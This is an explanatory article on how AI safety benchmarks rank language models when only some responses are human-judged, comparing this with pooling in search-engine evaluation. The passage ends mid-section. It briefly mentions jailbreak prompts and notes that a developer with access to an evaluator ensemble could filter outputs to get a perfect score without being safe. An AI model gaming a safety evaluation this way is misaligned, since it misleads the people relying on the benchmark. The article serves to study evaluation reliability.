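# Safety benchmark rankings when only some models' responses have been judged

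## How a safety benchmark ranks models, and why some responses go unjudged

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often AI models give harmful responses. The people who run it write a set of prompts, send every prompt to every model, use a written policy to judge whether each response is harmful, and rank the models from safest to least safe. Most of these benchmarks test language models, which reply to text with text. The prompts typically ask for something a model should decline or handle carefully, such as a medical opinion or help with a crime.

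Human readers usually give the most trustworthy verdicts on whether a response is harmful, but their work is slow and laborious, and new models keep appearing after they have finished. Many benchmarks therefore rely on human judgements of responses from only some of the models they rank. The responses sent to the judges are called the pool, a term from the evaluation of search engines, where assessors also read only part of what the competing systems return. A model outside the pool might have ranked differently if people had judged its responses too.

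### The table behind the ranking

A safety benchmark ranks models using a table with one row per model, one column per prompt and one response in each cell. In an invented example, people have judged all the responses of models A, B and C, and model D came out later.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Coverage | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | harmful | safe | 5/5 | 1/5 |
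| B | safe | harmful | safe | harmful | safe | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| C | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful | safe | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| D | unjudged | unjudged | unjudged | unjudged | unjudged | 0/5 | unknown |

A model's harm rate is the number of its harmful responses divided by the number of prompts, so model A's is 20%. Coverage is the share of a model's responses that have a reference judgement, the label that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A, B and C are pooled models. D is a newcomer, meaning it is ranked but none of its responses were in the pool.

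The table doesn't determine D's rank, because D's five responses could all be safe, which would put it first, or all harmful, which would put it last. To rank D, someone has to fill in its row another way, and every way of doing so relies on an assumption about responses that no human judge has read.

### What full judgement costs

Some benchmarks start with a judgment for every response. For *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to draft 939 English questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, then put them to six models from that year. Three annotators independently marked each of the 5,634 responses as harmful or harmless, then settled their disagreements through discussion. They counted refusals, rebuttals of the question's premise and general advice with a disclaimer as harmless, and they usually counted a response as harmful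 if it did what the user asked.

The bill is a multiplication: 6 models × 939 prompts × 3 raters = 16,902 judgements. Every further model adds 2,817.

Having people rate every response becomes impractical with larger prompt sets. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops tests for AI systems. Its official set holds 12,000 prompts, so three raters per response would mean 36,000 judgements for each system. Assuming one minute per judgement, that is 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks for one person. Besides scale, Ghosh and colleagues cite the difficulty of getting repeatable judgements from people as a reason against full human rating.

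### Full labels for the early models, none for the later ones

*Do-Not-Answer* includes human judgments of every response from its six pooled models, but none for models released since 2023. A researcher who wants to add a current model can recruit new annotators, who may draw the line between harmful and harmless differently from the original three, or use an automatic judge (a language model or classifier that labels responses in place of people). Either way, the new model's responses are labeled by different judges from those who labeled the original six models' responses.

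*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) presents a Chinese-language benchmark whose public records contain each prompt, the response, the model's name, a reference label and the outputs of seven automatic judges. The release omits the procedure that produces the reference labels, including the prompts for the reference judges and the rules for settling conflicts. Outsiders can therefore use the published labels to re-examine the models already included, but they cannot use the same procedure to label a later model's responses.

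### A labelled sample, and an automatic judge for everyone

AILuminate instead uses an ensemble of language models to give one verdict on each response from every system, pooled or not, and people check a small percentage of the responses. To train these evaluators, MLCommons hired two companies to label responses that several AI systems had given to practice prompts, which were drawn separately from the same stock as the official prompts. Three raters marked each sampled response as violating the policy or not, and the majority decided. MLCommons then used these labels to fine-tune (train further) the language models in the ensemble.

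A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the ensemble marks as violating. MLCommons turns this score into one of five grades. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score of 0.1% or less. The other four depend on the ratio of the system's score to a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems among small models with relatively open weights and uses the worse of their two scores. A system earns "Very Good" if its score is at most half the reference, and "Poor" if its score is at least three times the reference.

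MLCommons combined the evaluators in a way that prioritized missing few violations and getting repeatable results, which led to a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues name evaluator error as the largest source of error they have observed, and they warn that a system's error band can span more than one grade. They argue that the false alarms also inflate the reference's score, which offsets much of the effect on grades. That offset depends on the ensemble erring about as often on the tested system as on the reference systems. This is reasonable to hope for if the systems write alike, but much less so if the tested system's responses look unlike anything in the labelled sample.

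MLCommons keeps the fine-tuning data and the make-up of the ensemble secret because a developer with access to the ensemble could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. This precaution makes sense, but it also prevents readers of the results from telling which ranked systems supplied labelled responses and which are newcomers.

*Schützen* (2026), a study of model safety in Bulgarian and German, follows a similar plan with ready-made judges. Annotators labelled a subset of the responses, and the researchers compared four automatic evaluators with those labels. They then ranked 15 models by their percentage of safe responses.

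### Human review of flagged responses only

People can also judge only the responses that an automatic filter has flagged. No public safety benchmark appears to document a ranking made this way, and the nearest example is a developer's internal test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, says that the company expects the results of its automated safety evaluations to vary and therefore reviews flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. The version on the company's website, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gives results as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, and does not rank the model against other developers' models. The company's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that such a review found the apparent losses in safety to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

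Reviewing only flagged responses can clear those that the filter wrongly flagged, but it misses any harmful responses that the filter let through. How much that matters depends on the filter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an audit in which two of the paper's authors labelled 100 responses that an automatic judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, without seeing its verdicts. They disagreed with the judge on 14 responses, 13 of which were harmful ones it had called safe, so reading only the flagged half would have revealed just one error.

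*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for another judge. Annotators relabelled about 11% of 76 flagged responses as safe and disagreed with under 2% of 76 unflagged ones. The study sampled the two groups equally, but in ordinary use the unflagged group is often far larger, so even a low error rate there can leave many harmful responses undetected. If a filter flagged 50 of 1,000 responses and the same rates held, reviewers of the flagged 50 would clear about 6, while about 16 harmful responses would go unreviewed among the other 950. The figure of 16 is a rough illustration, because the rate behind it comes from an average of little more than one disagreement per annotator.

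A ranking can be wrong if the filters miss more harm in one model's responses than in another's. The model whose failures are harder to recognise would then rank as safer, and even careful human review would not correct the error.

### Stability, validity and Kendall's τ

A ranking's stability is how little its order changes when the prompts, responses or judgements are resampled. Its validity is how closely that order matches the one that complete, correct judgement would give. A ranking can be stable without being valid. For example, a judge that always mistakes one model's detailed warnings for harmful instructions will produce the same wrong order on every run.

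Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe a similar distinction in measurement science between precision (how consistent repeated measurements are) and accuracy (how close they are to the true value). They also discuss construct validity, which is whether a score is a defensible stand-in for real-world safety. This is broader than validity as used here, because a ranking could match complete human judgement perfectly and still be a poor guide to the harm users encounter.

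The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ. To compute it, take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. A pair whose order differs is a swap. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − swaps) / all pairs.

The result ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Four models make six pairs. If judging every response ranks them A, B, C, D, from safest to least safe, three faulty rankings compare with that order as follows.

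| Ranking from partial judgement | Swaps | τ |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | A–B | (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 |
| A, B, D, C | C–D | (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 |
| D, A, B, C | A–D, B–D, C–D | (3 − 3)/6 = 0 |

The upper two rows have the same τ, although one has the wrong model as safest and the other only swaps the bottom two. This is because Kendall's τ counts swaps regardless of where they occur. The problem is harder to notice in a longer list, where a few swaps barely lower τ. The 15 models in *Schützen*, for example, make 105 pairs. If a new model that belongs in third place is ranked first, two pairs are swapped and τ is still 0.96. A buyer who takes the top model would then choose the wrong one, so the top ranks need to be checked separately, alongside τ.

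*Do-Not-Answer* allows the same calculation on real data, because people and two automatic judges scored the responses of all six models. The automatic judges were GPT-4 and Longformer, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues trained as a classifier on the human labels.

| Model | Harmful responses of 939 (people) | Harm rate, people | Harm rate, GPT-4 as judge | Harm rate, Longformer |
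|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude | 16 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna | 52 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

GPT-4's judgments give the same ranking as the human judgments, except that ChatGPT and Claude swap places. This reverses one of the 15 pairs, so τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Longformer reproduces the human order exactly. Its result is more relevant to new models, because Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on each model after training it on the other five.

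However, six models from 2023 are limited evidence, and their harm rates were spread out enough to make the order easy to recover. Both judges put ChatGLM2's harm rate two percentage points too low, but it still ranked last because no other model's rate was close. The two models that GPT-4 swapped differed by two harmful responses in the human count. If a benchmark compares several models with similar harm rates, errors as large as those in this table would be enough to change their order.

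### What reviews of safety benchmarks have found

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only measure is a binary rate, such as harmful versus harmless, which gives a minor lapse the same weight as a dangerous one. The review also found that 81% test only for risks their makers defined in advance, and 89% use a fixed dataset. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty, they typically do so in a disclaimer. Benchmark makers who do more mostly address the reliability of the judging, by taking majority votes among raters and reporting how often annotators agree. These agreement statistics cover only the responses that annotators read, so they provide no information about a model whose responses were never judged.

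Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, make a similar complaint about tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. The common prompt sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, researchers often use a subset without documenting how they chose it, and different teams rely on different automatic judges. Theirs is a position paper, but these practices directly affect whether two published harm rates are comparable.

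McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 language model benchmarks, on safety and other subjects, and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. All 26 carried significant risk in at least one of five areas. AILuminate scored highest, averaging 74 out of 100, though McGregor and several of his co-authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. The scores reflect expert opinion about the precautions each benchmark's makers took and do not measure the error in any ranking. One of the 57 problems is an evaluator that performs poorly across all systems, and the makers of most of the benchmarks had taken some precaution against it. A different problem is a judge that does well on the pooled models but badly on new ones, which a check on pooled responses alone would not reveal.

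## How pooling works in search evaluation, and how it misranks systems

Search-engine researchers had to deal with unjudged outputs long before safety benchmarks existed. To compare search engines, they need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to each query. In the first experiments, in the 1960s, people judged every document for every query, which is practical only for small collections. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling, in which people judge only the documents that search systems rank near the top.

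Pooling became standard through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluation workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Participants submit runs, each consisting of one system's ranked results for every query. A query corresponds to a prompt in a safety benchmark. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the collection from the 1999 workshop, TREC-8, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. Judging every document for every query would have taken more than 26 million decisions, but with pooling the assessors made 86,830.

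### Depth-k pooling, step by step

The usual form is depth-k pooling, which takes the top k results from each list. For each query, it works as follows.

1. Each participating system searches the same documents and returns a ranked list.
2. The organisers take the top k documents from each list.
3. They merge these documents and remove duplicates, which leaves the pool.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant.
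5. The organisers treat every document outside the pool as not relevant and score each list.

For each query, TREC-8 pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs. That could have produced 7,100 different documents, but the runs overlapped so much that the average pool held only 1,737.

Organisers differ on the order in which assessors should read the pool. TREC originally sorted documents by identifier, so that assessors couldn't tell which systems had returned a document or how highly they had ranked it. NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation series, starts with the documents that many systems ranked highly. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) compared the two orders using 259,000 labels and found that the NTCIR order tends to make assessors favour popular documents. It also made scores slightly more robust for systems outside the pool, probably because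 those systems return many of the same popular documents. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to depth-k pooling, but *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) still describes it as the most common strategy.

The last step, treating unjudged documents as not relevant, is based on the assumption that the pool contains most of the relevant documents and that the few it misses make little difference. This should be true if many good and varied systems have each contributed their top results.

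### How a newcomer loses its rank

In an invented example, the pool for two queries comes from systems A, B and C, with k = 2. System D is added after the assessors have finished. Each system's score is the share of its top two results that are relevant.

| System | Results for query 1 | Results for query 2 | Score from the pool's judgements | Score with every document judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
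| A | d1, d2 | e1, e2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | d1, d3 | e2, e3 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| C | d3, d4 | e3, e4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| D | d1, d5 | e5, e6 | 1/4 | 4/4 |

A, B and C return twelve results between them, including four duplicates. The assessors judge the eight distinct documents, d1 to d4 and e1 to e4, and mark d1, d2 and e2 relevant. D gets credit for d1 because A and B also returned it. D's other three results are also relevant, but they are scored as irrelevant because no assessor has judged them.

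D ranks third under the pool's judgements, behind A and B, but would rank first under full judgement. Two of the six pairs of systems swap order, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Only the score of D, the newcomer, is wrong.

With this measure, the rule can only lower a newcomer's score. On a safety benchmark, the corresponding rule would count unread responses as not harmful, which would make a newcomer look safer than it is.

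### When the method is fair

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call a test collection reusable if it fairly evaluates runs that did not contribute to its pools. That depends on two conditions:

- The pool must be deep enough. Each list has to extend far enough down that few relevant documents remain below the cut. In the example, a larger k might have brought in d5 from further down A's list.
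- The pooled systems must be diverse enough. If they all search in much the same way, they miss the same kinds of document. Had C worked like D, it might have supplied d5, e5 and e6 even with k at 2.

A large pool isn't necessarily diverse, because ten variants of one system may return mostly the same documents, however many top results are pooled from each.

### Why early rankings held despite missed documents

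Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, investigated whether TREC's judgements were good enough to compare systems fairly. He concluded that pooling had probably missed many relevant documents, which made systems' recall (the share of all relevant documents that a system finds) look higher than it was. The relative performance of systems still appeared reliable.

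Zobel used an early form of the leave-out test to estimate the harm to a newcomer, removing the relevant documents that only one pooled run had contributed and then scoring that run again. Buckley and colleagues report that scores changed by an average of 2.2% on the TREC-3 collection and 0.5% on TREC-5. Replacing the assessors or choosing different queries can change scores by as much, so researchers treated the differences as noise. Zobel also simulated shallower pools, which substantially reduced quality at a depth of 10 but not at 50.

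The rankings held because the missed relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, according to *Incompleteness*, a NIST slide summarising the work. Suppose three systems find 50, 40 and 30 relevant documents, and the pool misses a tenth of each system's total. Their counts fall to 45, 36 and 27, and the order stays the same. If all twelve missed documents came from the second system instead, its count would fall to 28, below the third system's 30.

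The missed documents were much less evenly spread across queries. Some queries, especially those with many known relevant documents, had many more still to find. Zobel therefore proposed giving more judging time to the promising queries, which would find more relevant documents for the same effort. According to Sakai and colleagues, TREC did not adopt the proposal for fear of introducing bias.

### How a growing collection fills the pool with one kind of document

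Buckley and colleagues found a case where the missed documents were not evenly spread. They studied AQUAINT, a collection of 1,033,461 news stories used in TREC 2005. The organisers pooled 50 runs to a depth of 55. The runs were unusually diverse, and many involved human interaction. The same 50 queries had also been used with an older collection of about 528,000 documents, so the researchers could compare the relevant documents that pooling had found in each.

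They measured how often relevant documents contained the words of the query's title, the short phrase that states the subject. For a set C of documents and a query with t title words,

titlestat = (1/t) × the sum, over title words w, of C(w) / min(|C|, df(w)).

Here C(w) is the number of documents in the set that contain the word, |C| is the size of the set, and df(w) is the number of documents in the whole collection that contain the word. The minimum keeps a rare word from lowering the result just because too few documents contain it. A value of 1 means that every title word appears in every document in the set, or in as many as possible if the word is rare, and 0 means that no document in the set contains any title word.

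The known relevant documents had an average titlestat across queries of 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT. Titlestat was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 queries.

Buckley and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the collection relative to the depth of the pool. Well-designed search systems rank documents containing the query's words near the top. Doubling a collection roughly doubles the number of such documents, while the pool stays the same depth. As the collection grows, these documents eventually fill the pool, and assessors never see relevant documents that express the subject in other words. The two collections also differed in their assessors and in the dates and types of their documents, but the researchers thought these factors were unlikely to be the cause.

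More direct evidence came from one unusual run, submitted by Buckley's company, Sabir Research. The system built each search from the 250 terms that occurred most often in documents already known to be relevant in the older collection, instead of relying on the query's own words. The run contributed 2,750 documents to the pools, including 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. The titlestat of those 405 was only 0.530, so relevant documents with fewer title words existed, and the other runs had missed them.

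The pooled run scored 0.266 on mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a system finds many relevant documents and ranks them near the top. If the documents that only this run contributed had been left out of the pool, it would have scored 0.202, almost a quarter less. Its original score was only slightly above the median, so even a middling system can score much lower when it is left out of the pool.

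The same paper raises doubts about two collections of 25 million web pages that TREC built in 2004 and 2005. Titlestat for their relevant documents was about 0.9, and even at rank 1,000 the retrieved documents contained title words at a high rate. The leave-out test gave a fairly mild average change of 3.9% for the 2005 collection. However, nearly all the pooled systems searched by title words, so leaving one out rarely removed a kind of document that the others had not also supplied. Buckley and colleagues call their evidence of bias circumstantial because no submitted run searched differently enough to reveal it.

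This limitation comes from the design of the test, so it applies to safety benchmarks as well as search. If all the models in a safety benchmark's pool shared a habit of phrasing, leaving them out one at a time could not show how well the judgements work for a model without that habit.

### Pools built only from traditional systems

Neural search systems made the question more pressing because they can return relevant documents that use different words from the query. They use trained language models to compare meanings, whereas traditional systems such as BM25, a standard ranking formula, score documents mainly by the words they share with the query.

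In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues tested whether judgements of traditional systems' results could be used to rank neural systems. They used the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, a set of search tasks with large amounts of training data. It had 43 queries, and its pools included the top 10 results from each neural and traditional run. Teams had submitted 27 neural and 11 traditional runs for the document task, and 26 neural and 11 traditional runs for the passage task, which involves shorter texts.

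The researchers randomly chose about half of the traditional runs, built a depth-10 pool from those alone, and used it to rank the remaining traditional runs and all the neural ones. When they chose a run, they also added any other runs from the same team to the pool, so that no run outside the pool was a close variant of one in it. They compared the resulting order with the order from the full pool, repeated this ten times and averaged τ. They then did the same with pools built from about half of the neural runs.

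The ranking used two measures, NDCG@10 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). NDCG@10 is higher when a system places highly relevant results near the top of its first ten. MRR depends only on the first relevant result for each query. The query scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and MRR is the average of these scores over all queries.

| Task and measure | τ for neural newcomers, traditional pool | τ for all newcomers, traditional pool | τ for neural newcomers, neural pool | τ for all newcomers, neural pool |
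|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, NDCG@10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Documents, MRR | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Passages, NDCG@10 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Passages, MRR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

With a traditional pool and MRR, the newcomers' ranking had essentially no relation to their ranking from the full pool. MRR is especially vulnerable because one unjudged document can decide a query's score. If a system's first result is relevant but unjudged, and the next relevant result that has been judged is fifth, its score for that query drops from 1 to 0.2. Yilmaz and colleagues warn that a researcher using such a pool could wrongly conclude that a neural system is worse than a traditional one.

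However, the comparison confounds the type of system with the number of systems, because half of the neural runs is more than twice as many as half of the traditional runs. Traditional pools were worse than neural pools even at ranking the traditional runs left out of them. On the document task with MRR, τ for traditional runs was 0.44 with traditional pools and 0.77 with neural pools. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, with more variety, might have made the traditional pools more reliable. Their reference order was also based on incomplete judgements, because it came from a pool only ten documents deep.

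### An old collection tested with modern systems

Voorhees and colleagues approached the same question by collecting new judgements. They ran five new systems on TREC-8, a collection finished long before neural search. Two were versions of BM25. The other three represented the main neural approaches: one reordered BM25's results, one compared numerical representations of meaning, and one learned how much weight to give each word.

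The researchers built depth-50 pools from these five runs and 52 old runs that had never contributed to the TREC-8 pools. After they removed the documents already judged, 3,842 remained. The new assessors reviewed the original judgements to learn what had counted as relevant, then judged the remaining documents without knowing which system had returned them. They found 158 relevant documents, about 4%, and none for 18 of the 50 queries.

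Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs twice, using the original judgements and the expanded set. For MAP, τ between the two rankings was 0.9933, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs swapped order. For precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, τ was 0.9991. None of the five new runs moved more than two places in the MAP ranking.

Rankings on individual queries were less stable than the overall ranking. For one query with 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and a neural run rose 53 places on that query. Its average precision increased only from 0.0022 to 0.0188, but most automatic systems had scored so low that this small gain put it ahead of many of them. The effect on the overall ranking, which averaged over 50 queries, was negligible.

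The researchers also tested how much the collection depended on its manual runs, in which people had intervened, for example by rewriting searches. They discarded the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed to the original pools, and replaced those runs in the pools with the new systems and the unpooled automatic runs. The replacements recovered fewer than 100 of the lost documents. Even so, τ with the original ranking was 0.9818 on MAP. The manual runs were far enough ahead to keep their lead without the documents only they had found. The automatic runs had mostly not returned those documents, so discarding them did little to lower the automatic runs' scores.

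### Why the findings differ

Yilmaz and colleagues found severe misranking of neural systems, while Voorhees and colleagues found almost none. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the pools. The TREC-8 pools they used were 100 documents deep and drew on 71 runs, including effective manual ones. The traditional pools that Yilmaz and colleagues simulated were ten documents deep and drew on about half a dozen runs. A collection can therefore score unfamiliar systems fairly if its pools are deep and draw on a wide range of runs. The necessary depth grows with the collection, since a depth of about 50 had worked well on earlier, smaller collections but not on AQUAINT.

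The ten best systems in each task of the 2019 track were neural, but the three neural systems in the TREC-8 experiment ranked only 52nd, 85th and 96th of 134 on the original judgements, because the researchers had trained them on other data and not adapted them. A poor system retrieves fewer relevant documents that were never judged, so it has less credit to lose. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of how the TREC-8 judgements would rank an excellent neural system.

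Voorhees and colleagues accept that a better-adapted system might have found more relevant documents. They consider a serious misranking unlikely, because such a system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on enough queries to change its average. Ruling out a serious misranking would require judging the whole collection.

The result also depends on how much researchers leave out of the pool. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) reports that results on the track's early collections were quite stable after one team's contribution was removed. This is compatible with the poor results for traditional pools, because other neural teams can still supply documents similar to the missing team's, but no team can do so once every neural run is removed.

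### When there are too many relevant documents

In 2021, the Deep Learning track's organisers enlarged its collections from 3.2 million to 11.9 million documents and from 8.8 million to 138 million passages, according to *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). NIST's judging budget covered 57 queries for documents and 53 for passages. The organisers had chosen the additional documents because they resembled pages with useful answers to past queries on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which may help explain why so many were relevant.

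The share of a collection that assessors read had been shrinking for years.

| Collection | Items in the collection | Average judged per query | Share judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, 1999 | 525,000 | 1,737 | 0.33% |
| AQUAINT, 2005 | 1.03 million | 756 | 0.07% |
| TREC web pages, 2005 | 25 million | 906 | 0.004% |
| Deep Learning passages, 2021 | 138 million | 204 | 0.00015% |

Judging only a small share of the documents is harmless if nearly all the unjudged ones are irrelevant, but in 2021 they were not. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, report that most queries had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample. Many relevant documents probably remain unjudged, and a new system that returned them would get no credit for them. The three researchers concluded that the collection was not reusable. Parry,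 Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, note that NIST discourages using the collection because its growth led to pooling bias.

The abundance of relevant documents also damaged comparisons between the pooled systems. Measures that depend on the total number of relevant documents were unreliable because nobody knew the total. Measures that use only the first few results don't need the total, but on many queries systems easily reached the maximum score, so these measures could not distinguish between them. The usual checks on a collection's quality also failed because they compare systems' scores.

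The organisers changed the process for 2022. Passage judgements rose from 10,828 to 24,004, and the share that went to duplicate passages fell from around 15% to 2%, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025). In 2021, the search for relevant passages had not met its stopping condition for 17 queries. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin also suggest, as a provisional remedy, defining "relevant" to reflect the ranking that evaluators want. If a query has thousands of acceptable answers but only a few excellent ones, a stricter definition leaves fewer documents to find and makes it easier to tell good systems apart.

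## Why judgements transfer less well between generated responses

A search judgement applies to a document, and many systems can return the same document. The runs pooled for TREC-8 overlapped so much that one judgement could often be used to score several systems. A later system will also return many documents that assessors have already judged, though it may lose credit for any they haven't judged.

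Each language model writes its own text instead of picking from a shared collection, and two models rarely write the same response unless it is very short. If people have judged six models' responses to a prompt, a seventh model will almost certainly write something they haven't read. Its coverage is therefore close to zero, however large the pool. Most models also generate text partly at random, so even a pooled model may respond differently when someone runs it again.

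*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) describes this problem for systems that answer factual questions. A program can use a document's identifier to look up whether assessors have already judged it, but answers have no identifiers. Voorhees and Tice therefore considered a reusable collection fundamentally harder to build for question answering than for document search. Assessors also disagreed about whether some responses answered the question, but this mattered less because the comparison between systems remained stable.

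### Four ways to reuse a judgement

Generated responses have no identifiers, so evaluators need a rule for deciding when an old judgement applies to a new response. In an invented example, a prompt asks how to open a neighbour's locked door. People have already judged two responses, marking a refusal safe and instructions for picking the lock harmful. A new model might give any of the three responses in the columns below.

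| Rule | "Sorry, I can't help with that" (safe) | Instructions for a different method (harmful) | "I can't help with that, but in theory…", then a different method (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: copy the label of an identical response | no verdict, unless the wording is identical | no verdict | no verdict |
| Answer pattern: "I can't help" means safe | safe | no verdict | safe (wrong) |
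| Similarity: copy the label of the closest judged response, if it is close enough | safe | probably no verdict | could be safe (wrong) |
| Single facts: harmful if it contains a step from the judged instructions | safe | safe (wrong) | safe (wrong) |

Exact matching makes few mistakes but covers little beyond stock refusals. The other three rules cover more responses by ignoring some differences between texts, and they fail when one of those differences determines whether the response is harmful. Matching by similarity is especially risky when two responses share most of their words. For example, a warning about a dangerous procedure may share most of its words with instructions for carrying it out.

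### Answer patterns in question answering

The closest historical evidence comes from TREC's question-answering tests, which began in 1999. A system returned one short answer to each question and a document to support it. An assessor marked the pair correct only if the answer was exact and the document showed that it was right.

After each test, NIST released a list of the documents in which assessors had found correct answers, and a set of answer patterns. A pattern is a template that a program compares with an answer, so it can accept both "Vesuvius" and "Mt. Vesuvius". NIST didn't intend these resources as a test collection, but researchers used them to score new systems.

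Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, first checked how well two scores reproduced the official human rankings of the systems that had taken part in the 2002 and 2003 tests. The lenient score required only that the answer match a pattern, while the strict score also required the supporting document to be on NIST's list. Kendall's τ with the official ranking ranged from 0.807 to 0.883 across both scores and years. In 2002, the strict score ranked 192 of the 2,211 pairs of runs in the opposite order from the official ranking. In 38 of those pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the margin needed to say with confidence that one run was better.

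The patterns rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording and accepted answers that the document didn't support. For example, one question asked for the first black heavyweight champion, and the correct answer was Jack Johnson. A system could return his name with an article that called Joe Louis the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get near the title. The name would match the pattern, even though the article never says that Johnson was the first black champion.

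These errors affected systems whose answers people had already judged, and the results were worse for new systems, whose answers had not been judged. Lin scored a set of answers that a person had found by hand for 100 questions. The set should have scored close to 1.0, but its strict score was 0.53 because many of its supporting documents were not on the list.

He then ran a leave-out test on each run, also leaving out the other runs from the same organisation. The top run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446 and from first place to seventh. Lin and Katz (2006), in *Building a Reusable Test Collection for Question Answering*, did a similar test on the 2002 runs, looking only at the supporting documents. The best run lost 31 percentage points, or 40% of its score, and fell from first to third. Good systems lost the most because they could answer hard questions, for which the pool had supplied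 few documents.

If all newcomers' scores fell by the same amount, researchers could still compare them with each other. Lin tested this by removing the contributions of two runs at a time and comparing their new scores. In 2002, 230 of the 2,211 pairs swapped order, including 48 whose official scores differed by more than 0.05. The largest official difference that reversed was 0.254, so two newcomers could be ranked in the wrong order even when their official scores were far apart.

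Lin and Katz attribute the damage mainly to shallow pools and a lack of variety. Each system contributed one document per question, compared with 100 per query in TREC-8. Many systems failed to find an answer, and those that succeeded often used the same document. More than a fifth of the questions had only one document on the list. A safety benchmark that collects one response per model has an equally shallow pool for each prompt, and its responses overlap even less.

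### Why the repair for question answering doesn't carry over

Lin and Katz built a more complete set of judgements by working backwards from the known answers. To find documents about the volcano that destroyed Pompeii, they searched for every article that contained both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius". They read all 28 and marked 15 as supporting the answer. Across 110 questions, they examined 6,009 documents and found an average of about 17 supporting documents per question, compared with 3.7 on NIST's list. The work took about 230 person-hours.

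Lin and Katz scored the 2002 runs with both sets of judgements and compared the two rankings. Kendall's τ was 0.87, and most swaps involved runs with very similar scores. NIST's list therefore ranked the pooled systems fairly well, even though it was unreliable for scoring newcomers. Lin and Katz argue that their own judgements should be fair to newcomers because those judgements didn't depend on what any system had returned. This is plausible, but comparing rankings of the original participants doesn't test it.

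The repair works because the collection is fixed and searchable, so evaluators can look for documents that no system has returned yet. A safety benchmark has no such collection of future responses, so its makers cannot complete the judgements in advance. They could write more example responses, but a new model would be unlikely to reproduce them.

### Judging single facts instead of whole responses

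A more flexible method reuses judgements about which facts a response should contain. TREC introduced it in 2003 for questions that needed longer answers. Assessors list the important facts, called nuggets, then check whether each response expresses them, in any wording.

Researchers now use nuggets to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents a search system has found. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls nugget-based methods the standard for measuring the relevance of long responses, and describes the nugget as a reusable unit.

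Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the process for TREC's 2024 RAG test. It has three steps.

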